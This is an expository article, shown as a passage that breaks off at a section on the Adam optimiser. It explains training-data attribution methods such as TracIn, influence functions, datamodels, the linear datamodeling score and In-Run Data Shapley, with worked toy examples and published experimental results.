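# TracIn and TRAK: Tracing a Model's Predictions to Its Training Data

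## What it means to trace a prediction to training data

Training data attribution gives each example in a model's training set a score for its effect on something the trained model does. If an image classifier labels a photograph of a boat as a truck, good scores would identify the training photographs that pushed it towards that mistake. Engineers use these scores to find wrong labels, decide which data to keep, and detect examples that an attacker has planted. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) proposed TracIn, and *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method of the same name. Both use a network's gradients to avoid retraining it for every example. Evaluating either method requires defining a correct score, which can be done in more than one way.

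### How a network trains

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An image classifier takes in pixels and outputs a probability for each possible label. The loss on an example is a number that measures how wrong that output is. It is close to zero when the classifier assigns nearly all the probability to the right label, and it grows as that probability falls. Training adjusts the weights to make the average loss over the training set small.

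The search relies on the gradient. For a given example, the gradient is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. A small step in the opposite direction therefore lowers the loss on that example. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeats this step many thousands of times. In its simplest form it takes one training example $z_t$ at step $t$ and updates the weights $w_t$ by

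$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t \nabla \ell(w_t, z_t),$$

where $\nabla \ell$ is the gradient of the loss and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. In practice each step averages the gradients of a batch of examples, and the procedure goes through the whole training set many times over.

A training run is one execution of the whole training process, with its own random starting weights and random data order. Training software usually saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals.

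An attribution method also needs a number to explain. Park and colleagues write this number as $f(z;\theta)$, where $z$ is the example whose prediction one wants to explain and $\theta$ are the network's weights. They call $f$ the model output function. It could be the loss on $z$, for instance, or the log-odds of the correct answer. An attribution method then takes $z$ and the $n$ training examples and returns one score for each training example. This definition does not specify what a score of, say, 0.3 means.

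### Two meanings of influence

The older meaning is counterfactual. Remove one training example $z_i$, train again on the rest, and see how the loss on the test example changes:

$$\mathcal{L}(z_{\text{test}};\theta_{\setminus i}) - \mathcal{L}(z_{\text{test}};\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ are the weights from training on the full data and $\theta_{\setminus i}$ the weights from training without $z_i$. A positive value means that the example helped. This is leave-one-out influence. It is easy to understand but takes a lot of computation, because scoring every example requires $n+1$ trainings (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*). CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, so scoring them all would take 50,001 trainings, assuming that one training per example gives a reliable score.

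The second meaning is historical, and it is the one behind TracIn. Follow a single training run, look at every step that used the example $z$, and add up how much the loss on the test example $z'$ fell at those steps:

$$\text{influence of } z \text{ on } z' = \sum_{t \in T(z)} \left(\ell_t - \ell_{t+1}\right).$$

Here $T(z)$ is the set of steps that used $z$, and $\ell_t$ is the loss on $z'$ just before step $t$.

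Suppose training uses a picture of a cat twice. The first time, the test loss falls from 2.00 to 1.80, and the second time it rises from 0.90 to 0.95. The picture's influence is the net drop in the loss over those two steps, 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. If every step uses one example, the influences of all the training examples add up exactly to the test loss at the start of training minus the test loss at the end. Garima and colleagues call examples with positive influence proponents and those with negative influence opponents.

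The two meanings give different results when the training set contains near-copies. Suppose it contains two identical pictures of the same cat. If one is deleted, the model can still learn the same thing from the other, so leave-one-out influence is close to zero for both, even if the pair matters a great deal. TracIn's definition instead credits each copy for the change in loss at the steps that used it. Garima and colleagues count this difference against the counterfactual definition. That seems right if the aim is to find out where a behaviour came from, but near zero is the correct answer for somebody who wants to know whether deleting one picture will change the model. TracIn's definition also has a weakness, because an example that happens to be used early in training gets credit for a fall in the loss that other examples would have produced a few steps later.

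### Influence functions

Long before deep learning, statisticians had a way to estimate leave-one-out influence without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017) brought it to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. The method uses a very small change in how much an example counts, instead of removing the example entirely.

Let $\hat\theta$ be the weights that minimise the average training loss. Now let the example $z$ count slightly more, by adding $\epsilon L(z,\theta)$ to that average. At the old minimum the average gradient was zero. At the new minimum the gradient of the enlarged sum has to be zero. If the weights move by a small amount $\Delta$, the average gradient changes by about $H\Delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average loss, with one entry for every pair of weights. So

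$$H\Delta + \epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta) \approx 0, \qquad \Delta \approx -\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Removing $z$ altogether corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$. Multiplying the resulting shift by the gradient of the test loss gives the estimated effect of removal:

$$L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta_{-z}) - L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

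The gradient on the right measures how hard the training example pulls on the weights. It is small for an example the model already fits well and large for an outlier. The gradient on the left measures which changes to the weights matter for the test example. Without the inverse Hessian between them, the formula would be a plain dot product, positive when a step that lowers one loss also lowers the other. The inverse Hessian corrects for the other training points, whose effect Koh and Liang describe as "resistance." Removing one example barely moves the weights along directions where the average loss curves steeply, because the rest of the data holds them in place, but the same pull moves them a long way along flat directions.

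A simple example is a model with one weight $\theta$, fit to the data 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 with the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2$. The best $\theta$ is the mean, 4. The gradient for the point 10 is 4 − 10 = −6 and the Hessian is 1, so the formula predicts that removing the 10 shifts $\theta$ by −6/5 = −1.2. The mean of the other four points is 2.5, so the actual shift is −1.5. The estimate has the right sign and roughly the right size, and it gets more accurate as the dataset grows and each point has less effect on $\theta$.

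This works because the loss in that example is strictly convex, so as a function of the weights it is shaped like a single bowl. The bowl has one lowest point, so "the weights without $z$" is uniquely defined. Training can reach that point, where the gradient is zero, and the bowl curves upwards in every direction, so $H$ has an inverse. Logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, has these properties when its loss includes a small penalty on large weights. When Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression model on 55,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST, the predicted changes in loss closely matched those from actual retraining.

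Deep networks pose two problems, and the first is the amount of computation and memory required. With $p$ weights, the Hessian has $p^2$ entries, and forming and inverting it takes on the order of $np^2 + p^3$ operations. Even a small network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which takes up four terabytes at four bytes each. The standard workaround approximates the product of $H^{-1}$ and one gradient through repeated, faster calculations, without forming the Hessian. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, note that one popular version often needs thousands of iterations to be accurate.

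The second difficulty is that the assumptions fail. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) identifies two conceptual problems. First, a network with more weights than its data can determine has many equally good minima, so $H$ may have no inverse. Second, practical training usually stops before it reaches any minimum. The usual fix is damping, which adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal of $H$ (or of a better-behaved substitute, the Gauss-Newton matrix) so that the inverse exists.

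Koh and Liang reported a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes for a small convolutional network that had not converged. That is encouraging, but the network had only 2,616 weights, and retraining started from the already trained weights instead of from scratch, which keeps the new model close to the old one. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, also retrained from the trained weights, using tiny networks on the Iris flower data, where they could compute the Hessian exactly. The rank correlation between estimate and retraining was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, and 0.508 without it. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. These drops occurred because the quadratic approximation of the loss fit poorly, since the Hessian was exact and retraining did not start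 from new random weights.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) are more forgiving in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, which splits the gap between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining into five parts. First, influence functions describe a restart from the trained weights, while retraining starts from scratch. Second, damping holds the weights near their trained values. Third, retraining a network that had not finished training also trains it for longer, which changes its predictions for reasons unrelated to the missing example. Only the last two parts, the linear approximation and the inexact inverse, are approximation errors, and for most of the networks tested they were at least ten times smaller than the rest. Influence functions therefore estimate fairly accurately how the network would change if one adjusted it to drop an example while keeping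 its weights and its other predictions close to what they are, rather than the effect of retraining without that example. Bae and colleagues argue that this is still good for finding influential or mislabelled examples, which is plausible, but it is little use for predicting what a newly trained model will do.

### Why the same data gives different models

Another problem with leave-one-out influence in a deep network is that two training runs on the same data end with different weights, which no improvement to the Hessian can fix. The starting weights and the order of the data are random, and image training often adds random crops and flips. The loss has many low points, so where a run ends depends on where it starts and the path it takes.

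Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same type of network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed. Average accuracy on the test images was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and runs that did well on one half of the test set did almost no better than average on the other half. The networks were practically interchangeable in overall accuracy, but they disagreed on individual images. One test image, for example, got the right label in only 36.2% of the runs. Jordan also replicated an earlier result that changing a single bit in the starting weights can produce the full amount of disagreement between runs, although this depended on the length of training. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports substantial disagreement between runs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and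 the much larger ImageNet collection, some of it even among correctly classified images.

Attribution deals with individual predictions, and these differ between runs. If someone removes an example and retrains with a new random seed, the loss on a test image changes partly because of the removal and partly because of the seed. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured the two parts. For small image classifiers, they retrained ten times without each training example in turn, kept the last five checkpoints of each run, and tested whether the average effect on each test image differed from zero. A p-value below 0.05 is the usual threshold for saying that it does. On a 500-image sample of CIFAR-10, the average p-value was 0.69 when the starting weights varied and 0.49 when only the order of the data varied. On 150 images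 of three handwritten digits, the figures were 0.33 and 0.025. So for a typical pair of training and test images, the effect of removal was indistinguishable from noise, except on the easier digit task with fixed starting weights. One image in 500 should matter more than one in 50,000, so these small training sets probably make leave-one-out look more reliable than it is on larger ones. Nguyen and colleagues found a few pairs with a strong, consistent effect, and they advise trusting attributions only for pairs like these.

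Influence estimates that take little compute have the same problem, because they start from the weights of a particular run. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, trained a small digit classifier twice and swapped the positions of two training images between the runs. One of the images received a high influence score when it came early and a much lower one when it came later. Across many random orders, influence functions, TracIn and TRAK each identified different examples as influential when the order changed. The experiment was small and was meant to motivate a rival method, but its result is consistent with the other evidence.

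In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) account for the randomness of training by treating each run as a single draw from a distribution of possible models, which the dataset determines. The effect of an example is then the difference between the distributions with and without it. This difference may be in the average output or in the spread. In a toy regression problem, they found a training point whose removal hardly changed the average prediction but made the predictions vary far more from run to run. They also show that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate the result of differentiating through a long training run step by step, even if the loss is not convex. This justifies using influence functions in deep learning better than their original derivation did. However, the framework describes what happens across runs,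 and someone with one deployed network may care only about that network, with all its randomness held fixed.

### Scoring the scores

If removing one example has too small an effect to see, one can remove many at once. Park and colleagues based their accuracy measure, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), on this idea. For one test example $z$, it works as follows.

1. Compute the attribution scores $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_n$ of all the training examples.
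2. Draw $m$ random subsets of the training set, all of the same size, for instance half of it.
3. Train a new model on each subset and record its output $f$ on $z$.
4. For each subset, add up the scores of the examples it contains. The sum is the predicted output.
5. Rank the subsets by predicted output and by actual output, and compute the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

The result is 1 if the orders match exactly, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The method's LDS is the average of this result over many test examples.

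Suppose a training set has three examples with scores $a = 0.3$, $b = 0.1$ and $c = -0.2$, and the output is the log-odds of the correct answer.

| Subset | Predicted output | Rank | Output after retraining | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {a, b} | 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 | 1 | 2.0 | 1 |
| {a, c} | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 | 2 | 1.7 | 3 |
| {b, c} | 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 | 3 | 1.8 | 2 |

The ranks differ by 0, 1 and 1, so Spearman's formula gives $1 - 6(0+1+1)/(3\cdot(3^2-1)) = 0.5$. Only the order counts, so it doesn't matter that the predictions are far from 2.0. With three subsets the score can take just four values, so a real evaluation needs more subsets. Park and colleagues find 100 to 500 retrained models sufficient, though noise in the retrained models' outputs limits the score that even a perfect method can get.

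Step 4 assumes that the effect of a group is the sum of the effects of its members. Most attribution methods rely on this assumption, called additivity, explicitly or implicitly. It fails for the two identical cat pictures, because each has almost no effect alone but together they may have a large one. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that the true joint influence of a group of related examples is often larger than the sum of their individual influences. Random subsets reduce the problem because they rarely leave out a whole cluster of similar images at once. For the same reason, a good LDS doesn't guarantee that a method can predict the effect of deliberately deleting such a cluster.

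*Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) tested how well additive scores can predict a network's output. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and recorded, for every test image, the margin by which the correct label beat its closest competitor. For each test image, they then fitted a linear regression, called a datamodel, that predicts the margin from a list of 50,000 ones and zeros marking which training images were in the subset. The fitted coefficients, one per training image, are the attribution scores. On new subsets, the predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the actual margins, which were averaged over 100 networks per subset. That figure pools all the test images, which makes a high correlation easier to reach because some images are easy in every run, but the linear relation also held for the individual images plotted in the paper.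 It is surprising that a deep network's average output is close to a sum of contributions from single training examples, because the training process is highly nonlinear.

Datamodels in effect fit the quantity that the LDS tests, so Park and colleagues treat them as an oracle of sorts, a standard for methods that need less computation to approach. Each CIFAR-10 network took only 17 seconds to train, but training 300,000 of them still takes a machine with eight graphics processors about a week. Training that many copies is infeasible for a model that takes even a day to train.

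Even the LDS requires training the model a hundred or more times, so researchers often use tests that need less computation. The most common is to mislabel some training examples and check whether the method finds them. Koh and Liang flipped the labels of a random 10% of 4,147 emails in a spam-filtering dataset and ranked every email by its influence on its own loss. Checking emails in that order uncovered the flipped ones faster than checking those with the highest loss first. But a wrong label makes an example an outlier, and a method can be good at finding outliers yet unable to identify the examples behind a given prediction. For language models, the equivalent test is fact retrieval. The model completes a factual statement, and researchers check whether the top-ranked training texts express that fact. This requires no retraining, but it assumes that the model learned the fact from the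 texts that express it.

Removing training examples and retraining comes closest to the counterfactual meaning. The test is to remove the examples with the highest scores for one prediction, train a few new models, and check whether the prediction changes. Using datamodels to choose the images, Ilyas and colleagues estimated that removing fewer than 200 of the 50,000 training images, a different set for each test image, is enough to make networks misclassify about half of the CIFAR-10 test images. Methods differ widely on this test. Flipping the predictions for a fifth of the test images took 40 removals per image with datamodels, but more than 600 with the best of the less compute-intensive methods compared, which included influence functions and TracIn. The test examines only the top of each ranking, though, and requires separate retraining for each prediction.

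## TracIn: adding up the effect of each training step

TracIn builds on the historical definition of influence, which credits a training example with the fall in the test loss at the steps that used it. Garima and colleagues call this exact score TracInIdeal. They modelled it on the fundamental theorem of calculus, which recovers the total change in a function by adding up its small changes along a path. Here the path is the training run, and the matching result is a lemma: the scores of all the training examples add up to the total fall in the test loss. The proof is short. Every step uses exactly one example, so adding up all the scores counts every step once. With $\ell_t$ again standing for the loss on the test example $z'$ just before step $t$, the sum is

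$$(\ell_0-\ell_1)+(\ell_1-\ell_2)+\dots+(\ell_{T-1}-\ell_T)=\ell_0-\ell_T,$$

because everything between the first loss and the last cancels.

TracInIdeal is impractical because it requires knowing the test example before training starts and measuring the model's loss on it before and after every step. It also gives no way to divide the change in loss among the examples in a batch, since the loss changes once for the whole batch.

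### From loss changes to dot products

A first-order approximation solves both problems. Write $g_t(z)$ for the gradient of the loss on an example $z$ at the weights $w_t$. If a step changes the weights only slightly, then

$$\ell_{t+1}\approx\ell_t+g_t(z')\cdot(w_{t+1}-w_t).$$

Under SGD with one example $z_t$ per step, the change in the weights is $-\eta_t\,g_t(z_t)$. Substituting this gives

$$\ell_t-\ell_{t+1}\approx\eta_t\,g_t(z')\cdot g_t(z_t),$$

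with an error of the order of $\eta_t^2$. TracIn is the sum of these products over the steps that used $z$. The test example now enters only through its gradient, which one can compute long after training, provided one has kept the weights.

With a batch $B_t$ of $b$ examples, the step follows the average gradient, so the predicted fall in the test loss is itself a sum with one term per example. Each example gets its own term:

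$$\text{TracIn}(z,z')=\sum_{t:\,z\in B_t}\frac{\eta_t}{b}\,g_t(z)\cdot g_t(z').$$

The simpler method of splitting the batch's loss change equally among its examples would give helpful and harmful examples the same score, as Hammoudeh and Lowd point out in their survey.

In a small case, a linear model predicts $w\cdot x$ with two weights, both starting at zero. The loss is half the squared error, so the gradient is the error $w\cdot x-y$ times $x$. The learning rate is 0.1. Training first uses example A, with $x=(1,0)$ and $y=1$, and then example B, with $x=(1,1)$ and $y=0$. The test example is identical to A.

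| Step | Weights before | Training gradient | Test gradient | TracIn score | True fall in test loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, on A | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 2, on B | (0.1, 0) | (0.1, 0.1) | (−0.9, 0) | −0.009 | −0.00905 |

A is a proponent and B is an opponent, because training on B lowers the first weight, which raises the loss on the test example. The true changes add up to 0.08595, which is exactly the fall from the starting loss of 0.5 to the final loss of 0.41405. The TracIn scores add up to 0.091, about 6% too much. The scores also depend on the order of the data, even in this two-step run. If B had come first, its score would have been 0, because the untrained model already predicts 0 for it, so its gradient is zero.

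### Using saved checkpoints

TracIn in this form still needs the weights at every step and a record of what each batch contained. TracInCP replaces them with $k$ checkpoints, saved at steps $t_1,\dots,t_k$:

$$\text{TracInCP}(z,z')=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,g_{t_i}(z)\cdot g_{t_i}(z').$$

The derivation assumes that between one checkpoint and the next, training visits every example exactly once and the learning rate $\eta_i$ stays constant. It then approximates each visit as happening at the next checkpoint. In the toy model, with the final weights (0.09, −0.01) as the only checkpoint, A scores 0.083 instead of 0.1 and B scores −0.007 instead of −0.009.

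Garima and colleagues say that only an approximate version of the lemma needs the one-visit assumption, and that TracInCP is useful without it. Their main experiment didn't meet the assumption, because it saved a checkpoint after each pass through the data and used only every thirtieth one. Without the assumption, the scores no longer add up to the loss reduction, but that isn't necessary for ranking training examples.

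TracInCP scores every training example at every checkpoint, whatever the batches contained, so it does more than compress TracIn. Two identical examples always get the same TracInCP score, whereas their TracInIdeal scores almost always differ, by up to several orders of magnitude according to Hammoudeh and Lowd. Garima and colleagues consider the change an improvement, since the order of the data would be different in another run anyway. But the TracInCP score no longer records what an example did in the actual run. One can even compute it for an example that training never used, and it then estimates how much that example would have helped if training had visited it at each checkpoint.

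Garima and colleagues advise taking checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily, because the loss fluctuates at the very start of training, and after convergence the gradients are tiny and add little. They also warn that using only the final weights may give noisy scores.

The main computational burden is computing a gradient for every training example at every checkpoint, and storing these gradients if there will be many test examples. Random projection reduces the storage by multiplying each gradient of length $p$ by the same random matrix to get a vector of a much shorter length $d$. If the matrix's random entries are suitably scaled, the dot product of two short vectors equals, on average, the dot product of the original gradients. For ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images, Garima and colleagues used three checkpoints, computed gradients only for the last layer, and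 shortened each one to 1,472 numbers.

### The 2020 experiments

The main test was finding wrong labels on CIFAR-10. Garima and colleagues trained a 56-layer network on the correct data. They then changed the labels of 10% of the training images and trained again. Each new label was the wrong class with the highest probability under the first network, which made the mistakes plausible. Test accuracy dropped from 93.4% to 87.0%. They ranked the training images by self-influence, an example's influence on its own loss. A mislabelled image should rank high, because hardly anything else in the data pushes the network towards its label.

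More than 80% of the altered images were in the first 20% of the TracInCP ranking, compared with under 50% for both influence functions and representer points. The representer point method expresses a prediction as a weighted sum of similarities between the test example's last-layer features and those of the training examples. All three methods used only the last layer of the network in this test. TracInCP also did best on MNIST, where influence functions used all the weights.

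The result says little about counterfactual accuracy, for a reason that is visible in the formula. If $z'=z$, each dot product is of a gradient with itself:

$$\text{TracInCP}(z,z)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\lVert g_{t_i}(z)\rVert^2.$$

Self-influence only measures how long an example's gradients are. The test never compares the gradients of two different examples, which is necessary for finding out which training examples caused a given prediction. If every training gradient were given a random new direction but kept its length, the self-influence ranking would stay the same, while the attributions would be worthless. Garima and colleagues also showed that correcting the labels found by TracInCP raised test accuracy more than correcting those found by rival methods, but that follows from TracInCP finding more of them. TracIn did poorly in the removal test by Ilyas and colleagues, which is consistent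 with the view that doing well on the self-influence test doesn't show that a method's attributions are accurate.

The MNIST experiments checked the first-order approximation directly, using a network of 240,000 weights. Over all update steps and 100 test images, the predicted change in test loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change. So the approximation is good for this network, at least for the batch as a whole. The experiments could not check how TracIn divides credit among the examples in a batch, because there is no true division to compare with.

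Garima and colleagues then compared TracInCP with the full step-by-step TracIn. A single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full scores better than the last checkpoint did. Using several checkpoints improved the match, especially when they came from periods of rapidly falling loss. On CIFAR-10, different checkpoints also held different information. Deer and frogs made up a larger share of the altered images ranked highly by the checkpoint from epoch 30, while trucks made up a larger share at epoch 150. They attribute this to the network learning different classes at different times.

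Opponents can also be informative. A text classifier in the same paper sorted Wikipedia articles into 14 categories, including one for political officeholders. For the article on Manuel Azaña, a president of the Second Spanish Republic, the strongest opponents included articles on a Polish poet and an American pop singer, both labelled as artists. Both men were also politicians, so training on these articles led the classifier to associate political words with the artist category.

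### Credit or removal

In the toy model, TracIn and leave-one-out influence treat copies of a training example differently. Suppose the training set is two copies of A, and training alternates between them until the loss is practically zero. TracInIdeal gives 0.276 to the copy used first and 0.224 to the other, which add up to the full 0.5 fall in the test example's loss. Leave-one-out gives each copy zero. This correctly predicts the effect of deleting one copy, but it doesn't explain how the model came to fit the test example.

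*Reciprocity in Machine Learning* (Sundararajan and Krichene, 2022), which shares an author with TracIn, contrasts removal with credit for "actual work done during the training process". It uses both measures to study whether the users of a recommender system contribute as much through their data as they gain from other people's. Credit makes sense there because, if two people contributed the same data, a removal measure would assign no contribution to either.

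However, the TracIn scores of a larger group, say a hundred examples, aren't guaranteed to add up to the effect of leaving that group out of training. The lemma covers only the whole training set, where the comparison is with no training at all.

There is also a version of removal that stays close to TracIn. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, ask what would happen if one dropped an example from a single step $t$ and repeated the rest of the run with the same batches. To first order, the final test loss would rise by

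$$\eta_t\,g_T(z')^\top\left[\prod_{k=t+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_kH_k)\right]g_t(z),$$

where $H_k$ is the Hessian of the loss on batch $k$. The product in brackets is what TracIn leaves out. It follows the example's push on the weights through the rest of training, and each factor weakens the push in directions where a later batch has a steep, bowl-shaped loss. Wang and colleagues give the example of an early text about quantum computing. If many similar texts come later, they teach the model the same things and the early text hardly matters in the end. If it stays one of the few, it keeps its influence.

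In the toy model, dropping A from step 1 raises the final test loss by 0.086, less than A's TracIn score of 0.1. Without A, the step on B would have changed nothing, so the small harm from B's step also depends on A, but TracIn counts it only in B's score.

Deleting the whole product makes the formula almost the same as TracIn. Hammoudeh and Lowd show this for HyDRA, a method designed to estimate leave-one-out influence. HyDRA's fast version ignores the Hessians, and without weight decay it differs from TracIn only in using the test gradient from the final model at every step. So TracIn can approximate removing an example to the extent that later training doesn't change that example's effect. This is more plausible for examples used near the end of training than near the start.

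### What the last layer hides

A large network's full gradients are too big to store for every example, so implementations often use only the last layer's gradients, as Garima and colleagues did. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) found that this is a poor choice for text classifiers.

Yeh and colleagues call the problem cancellation. Nearly every training example changes the last layer's weights, but these changes largely cancel out, so the weights move little over training. Each example still gets a large score for its change. The researchers measure cancellation by adding up the sizes of all the individual changes to a set of weights and dividing by how far the weights moved overall. In a small news classifier, this ratio was 2,555 for the ordinary weights and 16,789 for the 102 bias terms, the constants that a network adds regardless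 of the input. Leaving the bias terms out of the calculation noticeably improved the scores.

They then computed TracIn separately for each layer of the same classifier, removed the strongest proponents or opponents of each test example, and retrained. Removing proponents should lower the probability of the correct class, and removing opponents should raise it.

| Weights used | Cancellation ratio | Average change after removing proponents | Average change after removing opponents |
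| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First layer | 1,863 | −0.077 | +0.045 |
| Second layer | 2,019 | −0.075 | +0.022 |
| Third layer | 3,126 | +0.012 | +0.006 |
| Last layer | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All layers | 2,368 | −0.065 | +0.046 |

With the last layer, removing the supposed opponents made the predictions worse. The first layer did about as well as all the layers together.

In a language model the first layer is the word embedding, a table with one vector of weights for each word. Yeh and colleagues therefore proposed TracIn-WE, which uses only this table. Although the table is huge, a text's gradient is zero for every word that the text doesn't contain, so the dot product reduces to a sum over shared words:

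$$\text{TracIn-WE}(x,x')=\sum_{w\in x\cap x'}\frac{\partial\ell(x)}{\partial\Theta_w}\cdot\frac{\partial\ell(x')}{\partial\Theta_w},$$

where $\Theta_w$ is the vector for word $w$. (The sum over checkpoints is left out here.) This looks like plain word matching, but the gradients pass through all the higher layers on their way down and carry information about context. For two sentence pairs in which "not" negated a similar statement, the term for "not" was 0.34. When one of the pairs had the phrase "not only" instead, the term was −0.05. Texts with no ordinary words in common can still influence each other through the start and end markers that the model adds to every input.

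The sum also shows how much each word contributes to the score. In one case, a harmless training comment was an opponent of a toxic test comment with a score of −9.2, and the word "lazy" contributed −7.6 of that.

On a toxicity classifier built on the language model BERT, removing the top proponents found by TracIn-WE lowered the probability of the correct class by 0.100 on average, compared with 0.013 for last-layer TracIn. These averages cover removals of 10 to 100 examples out of 50,000, with ten retrainings for each. The gain was smaller with RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT (0.030 against almost nothing). Yeh and colleagues reasonably chose this test over finding wrong labels. But the BERT experiments compared TracIn-WE only with last-layer methods and simple word-based scores, and in the small classifier the first layer had no clear advantage over the full gradient. The evidence therefore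 supports avoiding the last layer alone more strongly than it supports using the embedding. Yeh and colleagues also warn that their analysis may not apply to models that generate text.

### Examples with very large gradients

A gradient's length depends heavily on how badly the model fits the example. In logistic regression, the gradient is proportional to one minus the probability of the correct label, so an example with probability 0.5 has a gradient fifty times as long as one with probability 0.99. A few badly fitted examples can then dominate the ranking for almost any test example. Garima and colleagues removed misclassified training examples from their lists for text and ImageNet because these were strong proponents or opponents of many different test examples and so explained little about any of them.

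Gradient-based methods have the opposite problem with examples that the network has learned confidently, which they rank too low even if the network learned something from them. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) showed this in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*. They trained a classifier to separate frogs from aeroplanes and added 150 handwritten zeros to the aeroplane class, alongside 10,000 ordinary images. When the network later classified a handwritten zero, those 150 images were the obvious source of its prediction, but TracIn, influence functions and representer points consistently failed to rank them highly.

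Dividing each gradient by its length corrects this by turning the dot product into a cosine between −1 and 1. In the toy model, A's score at step 1 becomes 1 and B's at step 2 becomes −0.71, so B's importance rises from a tenth of A's to more than two thirds. In the experiment with the zeros, normalisation improved the ranking's score on a standard measure of retrieval accuracy by up to 25 times.

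A cosine doesn't estimate how much the loss changed, so the sum of the normalised scores is no longer meaningful. Normalisation also makes self-influence useless for finding wrong labels, since every example has a cosine of exactly 1 with itself. TracInCP does well on the 2020 test of finding wrong labels because its scores depend on gradient size, but that dependence gets in the way when looking for the source of a prediction.

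The cosine does not always make the estimates reliable, either. Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, trained a language model of 125 million weights on eight collections of text and retrained it without each collection in turn. They compared the real effects on toxic, biased and false test texts with estimates from the last checkpoint. The cosine beat the plain dot product in five of six comparisons, but its correlation with the real effects ranged from −0.40 to 0.52. Adding more checkpoints to the dot product helped in four of the six. The study covers only eight collections and measures the effects of whole datasets instead of single examples, but neither the cosine nor the dot product looks reliable here.

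### In-Run Data Shapley

One can also compute the scores while the model trains, using every training step. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) does this and gives TracIn a different justification. The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a group's earnings among its members. Each member gets the amount by which earnings rise when they join, averaged over the possible groups they could join. Computing this for a whole training set would require retraining the model on a vast number of subsets. The paper's method, In-Run Data Shapley, computes it for one training step at a time. The members are the examples in the batch, and a group's earnings are the fall in the test loss if the step uses only that group. An example's total score is the sum of its values over all steps.

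Under the first-order approximation, an example adds the same amount whichever others are present, so its Shapley value is just that amount, $\eta_t\,g_t(z')\cdot g_t(z)$. This is the TracIn score. A second-order approximation is more informative. Write $H'$ for the Hessian of the test loss. If the step adds up the gradients in the batch, the score at that step is

$$\eta_t\,g_t(z')\cdot g_t(z)-\frac{\eta_t^2}{2}\,g_t(z)^\top H'\sum_{u\in B_t}g_t(u).$$

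The extra term lowers an example's score if the rest of the batch pushes in the same direction. When A is alone in the toy model's first batch, its score is 0.095. When the batch contains two copies of A, each scores 0.09, and their sum of 0.18 is exactly the fall in the loss. Their first-order scores would be 0.1 each. The correction only applies to copies in the same batch. Unlike the formula of Wang and colleagues, it doesn't follow an example's effect through later steps.

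Computing a separate gradient for every example would slow training down a lot. The method avoids this in layers that multiply their input by a matrix, where an example's gradient is the product of two short vectors, the layer's input $a$ and the error signal $\delta$ that comes back from the loss. The dot product of two such gradients is $(\delta\cdot\delta')(a\cdot a')$. Training computes all four vectors anyway, so first-order scores take hardly any extra time.

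The experiments trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on the Pile, a large public collection of text. About 16% of the training texts had negative second-order scores. A new model trained without these texts needed around 25% fewer steps to reach the same test loss. This is good evidence that the scores can separate useful from harmful data in bulk, though it doesn't test the attribution of any single prediction. The scores also changed during training. General web pages helped with mathematical test text in the first few steps, then hurt briefly, and eventually made no difference.

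The test texts have to be available before training, which rules out explaining a surprising output afterwards. The suggested workaround is to save checkpoints and use them to approximate the scores. In the first-order case, this amounts to TracInCP.

### Momentum and Adam

All of these formulas assume plain SGD, but most large models train with Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the batch's gradient $g_t$ and one of its square, and updates the weights by

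$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta_t\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon},\qquad m_t=\beta_1m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2.$$

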